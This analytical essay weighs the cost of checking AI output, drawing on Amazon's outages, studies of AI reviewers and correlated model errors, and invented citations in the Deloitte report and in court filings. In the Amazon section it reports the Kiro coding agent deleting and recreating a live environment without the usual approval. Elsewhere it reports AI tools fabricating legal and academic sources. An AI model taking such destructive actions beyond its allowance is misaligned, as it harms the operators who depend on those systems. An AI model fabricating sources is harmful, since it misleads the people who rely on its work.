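The gap between 180% and 30% is slightly exaggerated. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, the increase in commits was 140%, still far above the increase in releases.

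Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains at each stage, including review. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, which is a hypothetical simplification, a stage produces

output = (½ × x⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3),

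where x is the amount of code coming in and h is human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. Doubling the code with the same human effort raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

A company in this position can hire more reviewers, make each review faster or let changes bypass reviewers. It is unclear whether using AI to help with review is enough. Newman and colleagues found that developers who did so had no less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because those with the most to review were the most likely to try it.

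The shortage of reviewers also raises the break-even error rate. When reviewers have time to spare, a review costs only their wages. Once a queue forms, each review also delays the changes waiting behind it. If that delay cost the hypothetical company $50 per review on top of the $25 in wages, its break-even error rate would rise from 5% to 15%. At an error rate of 10%, it would skip reviews it would have paid for before AI filled the queue. Hiring reviewers until the queue cleared would make those reviews worthwhile again, but managers have little reason to do so if their target counts only merged pull requests.

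## Amazon's outages and the dispute over human approval

A stable revert rate suggests that ordinary defects are under control, but it is weak evidence about the rare change that takes down a whole service. The press linked several Amazon outages between December 2025 and March 2026 to the company's AI tools. Amazon disputes most of this and denies a report that some engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

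### The Kiro disruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer failed for 13 hours in mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, use this service to see what they are spending. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

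Amazon confirms the failure and doesn't deny that its engineers were using Kiro. It blames misconfigured access controls and says that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Kiro normally asks for authorization before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than the company expected. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

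These accounts are compatible. Whether the mistake was the engineer's or the agent's, a destructive change reached a live system without the usual check by a second person.

It is harder to say whether AI tools make such mistakes more common. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that they do. In Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, Forrester analyst Brent Ellis expected more such incidents, because an AI uses whatever it can reach to achieve its goal, while human operators know what to leave alone. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research said AI's error rate should be compared with that of humans. Nobody outside Amazon can make that comparison without knowing how many changes its engineers made with and without AI tools. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which the Financial Times did not link to AI tools, did far more damage.

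The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Amazon first replied that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It then publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies can be true if the earlier incident happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. According to Tech Brew, Business Insider obtained an internal document that linked Q to an outage of Amazon's store, though this may have been a different incident.

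### The retail outages of March 2026

On March 5, 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for about six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Complaints on Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, peaked at about 22,000 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Amazon attributed the failure to a "software code deployment". It was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

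Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, devoted the next weekly operations meeting to the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common features, along with a "high blast radius", meaning that one mistake affected a great deal at once. It also mentioned new uses of AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards. Roytburg adds that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Outsiders can't tell whether that person was correcting an error or avoiding embarrassment.

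Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which incident this was, so the link between AI and the six-hour outage remains unproven. But its denial covers outages from a single week, while the briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, so the two accounts could both be accurate.

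Amazon also calls the cause of the one incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description, in which an AI tool gave a wrong answer and a person acted on it without finding the error. A company that looked for AI errors only in AI-written code would miss this kind. Amazon's other explanation, that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have, is more convincing.

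### The reported approval rule and the confirmed safeguards

The Financial Times reported that Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied this to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) and said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false.

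Amazon does confirm other safeguards. After the Kiro disruption, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Amazon also updated its internal guidance after the retail outages. So it accepts that a second person should be involved in some work on live systems, but denies having a rule specifically for AI-assisted changes.

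Internal documents suggest a broader response. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary program that added "controlled friction" to software changes in about 335 critical retail systems, including ordering and payments. The program would be consistent with Amazon's denial if it applied to all changes, whether people or AI wrote them.

No public figures show what these measures cost or how many outages they prevented. Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs, argued in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that peer review depends on the people Amazon had been laying off. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Many of the first group were middle managers, so the number of available reviewers probably fell by much less than the total number of jobs cut. Several engineers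 told the Financial Times that the cuts had left them with more urgent incidents to handle each day, but Amazon disputes that layoffs caused more outages.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, later gave a different reason to limit human approval. In an interview for *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. Hospital staff similarly stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. In the break-even formula, the detection rate falls as the number of approvals rises, so a company that requires approval for everything may get very little from it. Brandwine would reserve human approval for cases that absolutely need it. The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogy rather than measurements from Amazon. Amazon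 also sells agents, so it would benefit if customers thought agents needed less supervision.

### Why rare failures upset the calculation

The hypothetical firm stopped checking its documents when errors cost it an average of $6 per document. Suppose it also ships software changes, a check still costs $4, and one change in 10,000 causes a $2 million outage. Outages then add an average of $200 to the cost of each unchecked change, so a $4 check would pay for itself even if it caught only 2% of the changes that cause outages.

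But the firm's own records will probably make checking look like a waste of money. If it ships 1,000 unchecked changes, it has about a 90% chance of having no outage, in which case it will have saved $4,000 on checks and lost nothing.

| Unchecked changes (hypothetical) | Chance of no outage | Saved on checks | Expected loss from outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | $4,000 | $200,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | $40,000 | $2 million |
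| 30,000 | 5% | $120,000 | $6 million |

After 1,000 changes without an outage, the firm can be 95% confident only that its outage rate is below about one in 330 changes. If a check catches 60% of the dangerous changes, the break-even rate is one in 300,000, and the firm would need about 900,000 changes without an outage to be equally confident that its rate was below that.

Firms that do have an early outage overestimate the risk. A firm with one outage in its first 1,000 changes would estimate a rate ten times the true one, so it may overspend on checks for a while and learn little from the result. Suppose it ships 1,000 changes a month and introduces checks for 90 days. It would have an 89% chance of no outages with the checks and a 74% chance without them, so three months without an outage would be weak evidence that the checks had worked. Amazon makes many more changes than this, so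 it can learn faster.

A failure may also come long after the change that caused it. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a bug that Microsoft introduced in July 2026 while fixing the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 services. The bug locked up the servers only under a certain kind of load, and contributed to a major outage in November, more than three months later. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so such delays can happen with human work too. Even a cost that appears on a bill can go unnoticed. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon overspent by $1.8 million on an AI coding project and took nearly five months to notice.

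Brandwine has spoken since 2017 about the normalization of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice. The hypothetical firm's first 1,000 changes would encourage this.

Managers also get figures on output much sooner than figures on rare failures. Senior engineers wrote in a memo to Amazon's engineers, published in Terkowitz (2026), *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, that long-term outcomes are the best measure of work but can be delayed and hard to isolate. So the company had sometimes measured AI use or the number of code changes instead. They called these measures "deeply flawed" but found that the measures correlated well with the results that matter. That correlation could hold for years in a company where unchecked changes were slowly raising the risk of a large outage.

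Smaller incidents give an earlier warning. If the hypothetical firm had 20 minor incidents for every outage, it would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one minor incident in its first 1,000 changes. Amazon says it treated the Kiro disruption as such a warning. It added safeguards even though, by its account, the event had little impact and prompted no customer inquiries.

A firm can also make outages less expensive. If tighter permissions or gradual releases cut the cost of an outage from $2 million to $20,000, the expected loss would fall from $200 per change to $2, and a $4 check would not be worthwhile just to prevent outages. Restricting what Kiro could delete might have helped as much as a second reviewer.

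Or the firm can check only the riskiest changes, as it could with its difficult documents. If every outage came from the tenth of changes that touch critical systems, checking only those would cost an average of 40 cents per change and prevent as many outages as checking every change. This supports limiting the extra friction to a few hundred systems, if the firm knows which ones are critical.

Some bugs are too rare for testing to catch reliably, so they need a different kind of check. If a bug appears once in a million requests, a thousand test runs would have a 99.9% chance of missing it, yet a service handling a million requests an hour would encounter it about once an hour. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presents an AWS technique for finding rare bugs in open-source software by combining AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to establish how a program can behave. The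 technique would probably not have prevented either of the incidents in which Amazon acknowledges that engineers used AI tools, because one came from excessive permissions and the other from an outdated wiki.

### Surveys on letting agents change live systems

Many firms say they are willing to let agents change live systems without a person's approval, but a smaller share said so in August 2026 than in July. In July, 75% of respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents told VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, that their firms already allowed some such changes on the basis of automated tests alone, or were building systems to allow them within a year. In August, 56% said so, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

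Of the 140 respondents to the August survey, 16% worked at organizations without autonomous agents, leaving about 118 at organizations that had them. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If both months' samples had been random, the fall would be too large to attribute to chance, even with only 30 agent users in July. But neither was random, because VentureBeat readers and panel members chose whether to take part, and a separate group did so each month.

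People with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. That increase doesn't explain the fall, because the share among these people fell even further, from 88% to 61%. Other differences between the July and August respondents might explain it. A real change of 19 points in a month would be surprisingly fast for a question that includes plans for the coming year. The August figure combines 32% who already allowed some unreviewed changes in low-risk cases with 24% who were only working toward doing so.

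In an August survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test AI before release said that in the past year an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure for customers. This shows that automated tests miss some serious errors, but it doesn't measure how often. A firm where one release in 10,000 fails would have a 61% chance of at least one failure after about 9,400 releases.

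Firms can learn about rare failures sooner by studying one another's. If thirty firms each shipped 1,000 unchecked changes, there would be a 95% chance of at least one outage among them. But the other 29 would learn the cause only if the affected firm reported it accurately, and a company that sells AI agents has a reason to blame something other than its agents. Quinn could not recall AWS ever publishing a post demanding that the Financial Times correct its coverage of a routine outage, yet Amazon published two such posts within three weeks when the reports involved AI.

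## An experiment on how much AI document work must be checked

A company that runs critical software can start by checking changes to the systems where a mistake would do the most damage. A firm that uses AI to read financial documents can't narrow its checking this way, because an error could be in any figure on any page. One option is to decide what to check based on the confidence that the AI states in each answer.

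In *The Checking Problem* (2026), the independent researcher Ahuja measured how much checking this could save. Ahuja gave four AI models six kinds of financial document work and tried each model in three set-ups. Plain tools just did the task. Citing tools also had to cite a source passage for each answer, state their confidence in the answer, and decline to answer if the document did not support one. Self-checking tools did all this, then reread their output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up three times. The runs produced 5,093 elements, which are single answers such as a fund's management fee.

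### Passing a demonstration and passing in production

Ahuja judged every combination against two standards. To meet the demonstration standard, a tool had to get every element right in one run on one case, which is roughly what managers see in a new product demo.

The production bar had four parts. At least 99% of elements had to be right across all cases and repeats. The same input had to give the same output every time. At least 95% of cited passages had to appear in the source. Finally, if one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had to have the higher stated confidence at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

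Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration bar and 32 passed the production bar. Among the 25 that passed only the demonstration bar, 22 fell short on accuracy, 15 on confidence, 8 on reproducibility and 6 on citations. Three failed on reproducibility alone, so an accuracy test would have missed them. But most of the gap arises because one case is a tiny sample. A hypothetical tool that gets 95% of elements right still has a 54% chance of a perfect run on a document with 12 elements.

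Accuracy varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Elements right, all models and set-ups |
|---|---|
| Extracting fixed fields from fund documents | 100% |
| Screening names against a reference list | 98.3% |
| Summarizing a long filing with citations | 96.4% |
| Sorting clients into regulatory categories | 88.9% |
| Comparing terms across four filings | 88.1% |
| Reconciling a balance with a list of transactions | 79.9% |

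One model made most of the errors in reconciliation. It got 31.9% of elements right, while the other three got between 91.7% and 98.6%. It was about as accurate as a coin toss at telling whether a balance reconciled, and much less accurate at giving the size of the discrepancy. For reconciliation, choosing a different model would have removed more errors than most checks do. The figures for summaries and comparisons may overstate accuracy, because Ahuja scored only whether the cited passages and numbers appeared in the filings. A summary could score well and still leave out the most important point.

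### How stated confidence reduces the review burden

The review burden is the share of output that a person must inspect to keep undetected errors under a set limit, which Ahuja put at 1% of all elements. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 elements, of which 50 are wrong. No more than 10 errors may get through, so the reviewer has to find 40. The reviewer starts with the answers in which the tool has the least confidence and works upward. If the wrong answers all had the lowest confidence, 40 checks would be enough, for a burden of 4%. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the errors would be spread throughout the output, and the reviewer would have to inspect 800 elements to find 40 errors, for a burden of 80%.

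A reviewer can't know in advance how far up the list to check. Ahuja therefore used half of the cases to set a cut-off, below which a person checks every answer, and tested it on the other half. A firm would similarly set the cut-off during a trial and apply it to later work.

| Set-up | Elements right | Review burden | Combinations within the 1% limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
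| Citing | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Self-checking took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and broke the limit most often. The citing tools also broke it in three combinations, one fewer than self-checking and too small a difference to mean much, although Ahuja describes self-checking as the only set-up that did so. Self-checking raised the share of citations that appeared in the source from 93.3% to 95.2%, but did not detectably improve accuracy. Compared with the plain set-up, 4 combinations improved and 11 got worse, which could still be chance.

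Stated confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was right. Right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones only 52% of the time for summaries, 63% for tools that cite sources and 65% for tools that check their own work. The last two figures were both below Ahuja's threshold of 70%.

The 100% burden for plain tools comes more from the method than from the tools. Without stated confidence, the method finds no cut-off and sends everything to the reviewer, even in field extraction, where plain tools made no errors. A firm could discover that by checking a sample, and then skip most of the rest. Ahuja calculates that, with hindsight, a reviewer would have needed to check 37.5% of plain tools' output, slightly less than the 40% for citing tools. So a firm might get much of the saving just by learning how accurate a tool is at each task.

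Real documents are likely to be harder than the ones in the experiment. For four of the tasks, a script set the values first and wrote the documents around them, which gave exact answers but cleaner documents than most firms receive. Only the summaries and comparisons used real filings. The two bars reflect one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. The test was also small, with four models and three repeats.

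One of the answer keys also wrongly put a client in a category for large businesses, although the client's figures fell below every size threshold. Two models lost marks for answering correctly, and a third appeared perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja's automated checks all missed the error, which was found only because a result looked implausible.

### What the checking would cost

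Suppose a firm has a batch of 10,000 elements. A person takes two minutes to check each one, which costs $2, and finds every error in the elements they check. Each error that gets through costs $100. The citing and self-checking tools let through the full 1% that the limit allows.

| Set-up | Elements checked | Hours of checking | Cost of checking | Errors let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
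| Plain | 10,000 | 333 | $20,000 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Citing | 4,880 | 163 | $9,760 | 100 | $19,760 |
| Self-checking | 4,350 | 145 | $8,700 | 100 | $18,700 |

Tools that cite their sources halve the work of checking but barely reduce the total cost. The firm saves $10,240 on checks but loses $10,000 on errors. These amounts nearly cancel because about 2% of the elements it skips contain errors, and when a check costs $2 and an error costs $100, skipping checks breaks even at a 2% error rate.

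A fixed limit of 1% can cost far more than the cheapest policy. If an error cost $1,000, the total cost with citing tools would be $109,760, and the firm should check everything. If an error cost $20, the firm should use the plain tools and check nothing, because their 380 errors would cost only $7,600.

The example also assumes perfect reviewers, as Ahuja's calculation appears to do. If reviewers found only 60% of errors, a full check of the batch would still leave 152 errors in use (1.5%) with the plain tools and 268 (2.7%) with the citing tools. A firm with such reviewers could not meet a 1% limit even by checking everything once.

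Digit.fyi reports a survey by the AI company UnlikelyAI in which UK employers estimated that their staff spend nearly as long checking or redoing AI output (2 hours 30 minutes a week) as they do using AI (2 hours 41 minutes).

### Whether a second AI finds what the first one missed

Firms have a strong reason to let AI check AI work, because people's time is the expensive part of checking. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI review on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them and planted five errors in each. A single AI review found between 20% and 40% of the planted errors on average, depending on the reviewer.

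Two reviews found more errors than one, especially when they came from different models. In the main comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 57%. Two sessions of Claude together found only 43%. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together, so they tended to miss the same ones.

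Song could not show that the gain came from using a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The main comparison also used Claude's best run, and other mixed pairs found as few as 45% of the errors. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. On average, at most about a third of the reviewers' findings matched a planted error, though some of the rest may have been other real defects.

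A checker that misses 43% of errors can still be worth using if it is cheap. The hypothetical firm loses $100 on each missed error, and its agent gets 8% of documents wrong. With a person checking, each document costs the firm $7.20 in total, and 3.2% are still wrong when used. Suppose two AI reviews together cost 20 cents per document and find 57% of errors, with no false alarms. They leave 3.4% of documents wrong, and a person's check is worth its cost only above 6.7%. The firm therefore drops the human check, which cuts its total cost almost in half, to $3.64 per document, but lets slightly more errors through.

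### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

The value of a second AI depends on how often it makes the same mistake as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models pick the better of two responses and compared their picks with trusted answers. On one set of 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together. Pairs of these models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

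At an error rate of 8%, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. A second model that is right on 92% of all pairs would therefore expose only about 40% of the first one's errors, so its overall accuracy greatly overstates how well it checks the first model's work.

Hossain and colleagues also express the overlap as a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

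n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. By this formula the three leading models are worth 1.4 judges. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, less than the models' average of 71%.

Larger panels have the same problem. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

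Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, every model that gets the item right appears to make the same error, as two models did in Ahuja's experiment. This matters most for accurate models, which have few real errors to outweigh the false ones.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but Hossain and colleagues, who tested newer models, found almost no difference. Both studies found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. If that continues, AI models could become worse at catching each other's errors even as each makes fewer.

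People seem to share fewer errors than AI models do, at least in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A human checker may therefore catch errors that a second AI would miss, even if the person is less accurate overall.

### AI reviewers of code and of research proposals

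The software company that doubled its output came to rely heavily on AI reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens in public projects when only AI reviewers comment on a pull request. Developers merged 45% of the 281 pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

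This doesn't show that AI review is worse, because maintainers may comment mainly on changes they want to merge, and a good reviewer should stop some changes from being merged. Chowdhury and colleagues also looked at 98 abandoned pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem, such as a crash or a security hole. They blame this noise for some of the abandonment, but they did not measure the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy.

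An earlier analysis that they cite is better evidence of noise. It found that developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers. This is consistent with the low rate of wrong findings at Anthropic, because developers often ignore comments that are correct but unimportant.

Nobody can quickly test whether a research proposal is good, whereas a code reviewer can at least run the program. AI models also do poorly at judging proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%.

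With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best model barely beat guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure depends on how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept only pairs where researchers had a strong preference after discussing their disagreements and where the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. For work like this, an organization can't calculate a break-even error rate with any confidence, because its experts often disagree about what counts as an error.

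AI does much better at safety research when it can measure its own results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents looked for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery in AI models. Public tests already measure these problems, so the agents could test whether a method worked. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten problems the agents worked on.

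### Work that a program can check exactly

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of work that a machine can check. Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies each step of a proof written in its language against the rules of logic. If an AI writes a proof this way, people can know that the argument is valid without trusting the AI or reading the whole proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem is the intended one, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

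In the break-even formula, such a check has a detection rate close to 1 and costs very little. If a hypothetical check costs one cent and catches every error, and an error costs $100, checking saves money at any error rate above one in 10,000. Under the all-or-none rule, a firm should then almost always check everything, and a person's time no longer limits how much it can check.

Parts of ordinary office work also allow exact checks. Accuracy was lowest on reconciliation in Ahuja's experiment, but a short program can add up the transactions and compare the total with the stated balance. Another program can search a filing for each quoted passage, though it can't tell whether the passage supports the claim. Deciding which regulatory category a client belongs to can require legal judgment, and Ahuja had no independent way to confirm the answer key for that task. A firm could therefore have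 programs check the sums and quotations and use its reviewers only for the judgments.

Many people check an AI's answers by asking a second AI. Databox, which sells analytics software, surveyed just over 100 business users in June 2026 for *Using AI You Don’t Trust* (2026). In the previous month, 37% had checked an AI's answer by asking a different AI, the most common method, and 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, describes the same habit among UK business leaders. In the survey behind that article, 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

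Databox also gave its respondents an AI-written business summary with three real errors, along with the underlying data. Only 5% found all three, and 25% found none. Those who said they usually recalculated from the source found nearly three times as many errors as those who asked another AI. Both groups were small, and people who go back to the source are probably more careful in other ways.

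## Invented citations in court filings and a consulting report

Citation errors are the easiest to check against the source, because anyone can find out in minutes whether a book or court case exists. AI models sometimes invent sources, complete with authors, dates and page numbers. Lawyers and consultants are paid to work carefully, yet some have passed invented sources on to courts and clients.

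### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to penalize jobseekers who miss their welfare obligations. The work cost A$440,000, or about US$290,000, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher of health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed false references in it and alerted the media, Fortune (2025) reports.

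Emails and letters that DEWR released under freedom of information law describe the errors. Six of the report's footnotes cited a book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that does not exist. The report also quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. DEWR's staff later looked up every reference and could not find sources cited in about 20 of the 141 footnotes. Some of those sources may exist, so one in seven is a rough upper estimate of the share of footnotes that cited something AI invented.

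Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarize a legal case. It admitted that this probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI only for analyzing computer code. Deloitte also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

Deloitte first planned to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". It assured DEWR that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, a journalist asked about the invented quotation, which was in the main text. DEWR then demanded the final payment back. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the price.

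Deloitte maintained that the corrections to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) did not affect the report's findings. If so, the findings can't have depended much on those references. Deloitte replaced one nonexistent article, on regulating behavior through social security, with a real one about how the information commissioner's office is organized. The firm's risk chief directed what Deloitte called a comprehensive review, but the report had to be corrected again in February 2026.

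The government has since tightened its contracts. The Department of Finance's standard work orders now let contractors use only AI systems that the agency has approved, and require them to check the output and keep records. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes further clauses that make contractors fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI. Procurement rules that took effect in November 2025 also require agencies to consider a supplier's ethical conduct, according to a Department of Finance briefing. These changes don't guarantee that anyone checks the citations. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) described similar errors at another large consulting firm.

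### Invented cases in court

The best-known early example in court is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

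The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though late additions may raise that. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. But Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts only filings that a court discussed, so the numbers would also fall if judges stopped remarking on a familiar problem or if the remaining errors were harder to notice.

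Most lawyers in the database paid nothing. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analyzed a copy downloaded in October and found 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 158, or 27%, recorded a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, including awards of legal fees. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports another 2026 case, which ended with a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course on using AI. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which a federal appeals court issued only a reminder to take care, despite what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of bad citations.

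In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed false quotations from real cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When someone pointed out the false quotations, the lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

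In *LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal, the opposing lawyers found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The lawyer who cited them called them citation or formatting errors, then cited more fake cases, including some in a reply that admitted "a serious error". The filings contained 23 fake cases in all, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The court sanctioned the lawyer $5,000 for the invented cases and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal.

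### What the break-even rule recommends

The payments in the table are real, but the checking times and hourly rates used here are hypothetical. If a Deloitte employee paid A$200 an hour had taken five minutes to look up each of the 141 footnotes, the check would have cost A$2,350, about a fortieth of the refund. At 15 minutes each and A$300 an hour, it would have cost about a ninth of the refund. For a lawyer at $300 an hour, looking up 20 cases cited in a brief at two minutes each would cost $200.

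| Payment | Amount | Hypothetical cost of looking up the references | Chance of paying at which checking breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's refund | A$97,587 | A$2,350 | 2.4% |
| Median payment by US lawyers | $3,000 | $200 | 6.7% |
| *LeTennier* lawyer's sanctions | $7,500 | $200 | 2.7% |
| Largest payment in a US lawyer case | $110,204 | $200 | 0.2% |

Under the rule, Deloitte clearly should have checked the report. With so many bad footnotes, the report was almost certain to contain an error, so checking was worthwhile if there was at least a 2.4% chance that someone would notice and the client would demand its money back. Checking would also have protected the firm's reputation.

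Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone notices an invented case, and that 27% of the lawyers caught pay the median fine of $3,000. If a lawyer cares only about fines, looking up the citations would then save money only if about half of all unchecked briefs contained an invented case. Some fines are much larger than the median, which lowers this threshold, but fines alone still give lawyers a fairly weak reason to check.

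But lawyers risk more than the fine. Of the 587 US entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction, such as a suspension, and a published ruling can damage a lawyer's reputation for years. If getting caught costs a hypothetical $10,000 in total, the break-even error rate falls to 4%. In a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), specialized legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those rates are per answer, not per brief, and the tools have since improved, but the error rate for a brief that relied on several such answers would have been well above 4%.

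Software can make checking even cheaper. Hicks describes a free service from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, that developers can use to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. If using it took five minutes of a lawyer's time, or $25, even a lawyer who cared only about fines would find checking worthwhile at an error rate of about 6%.

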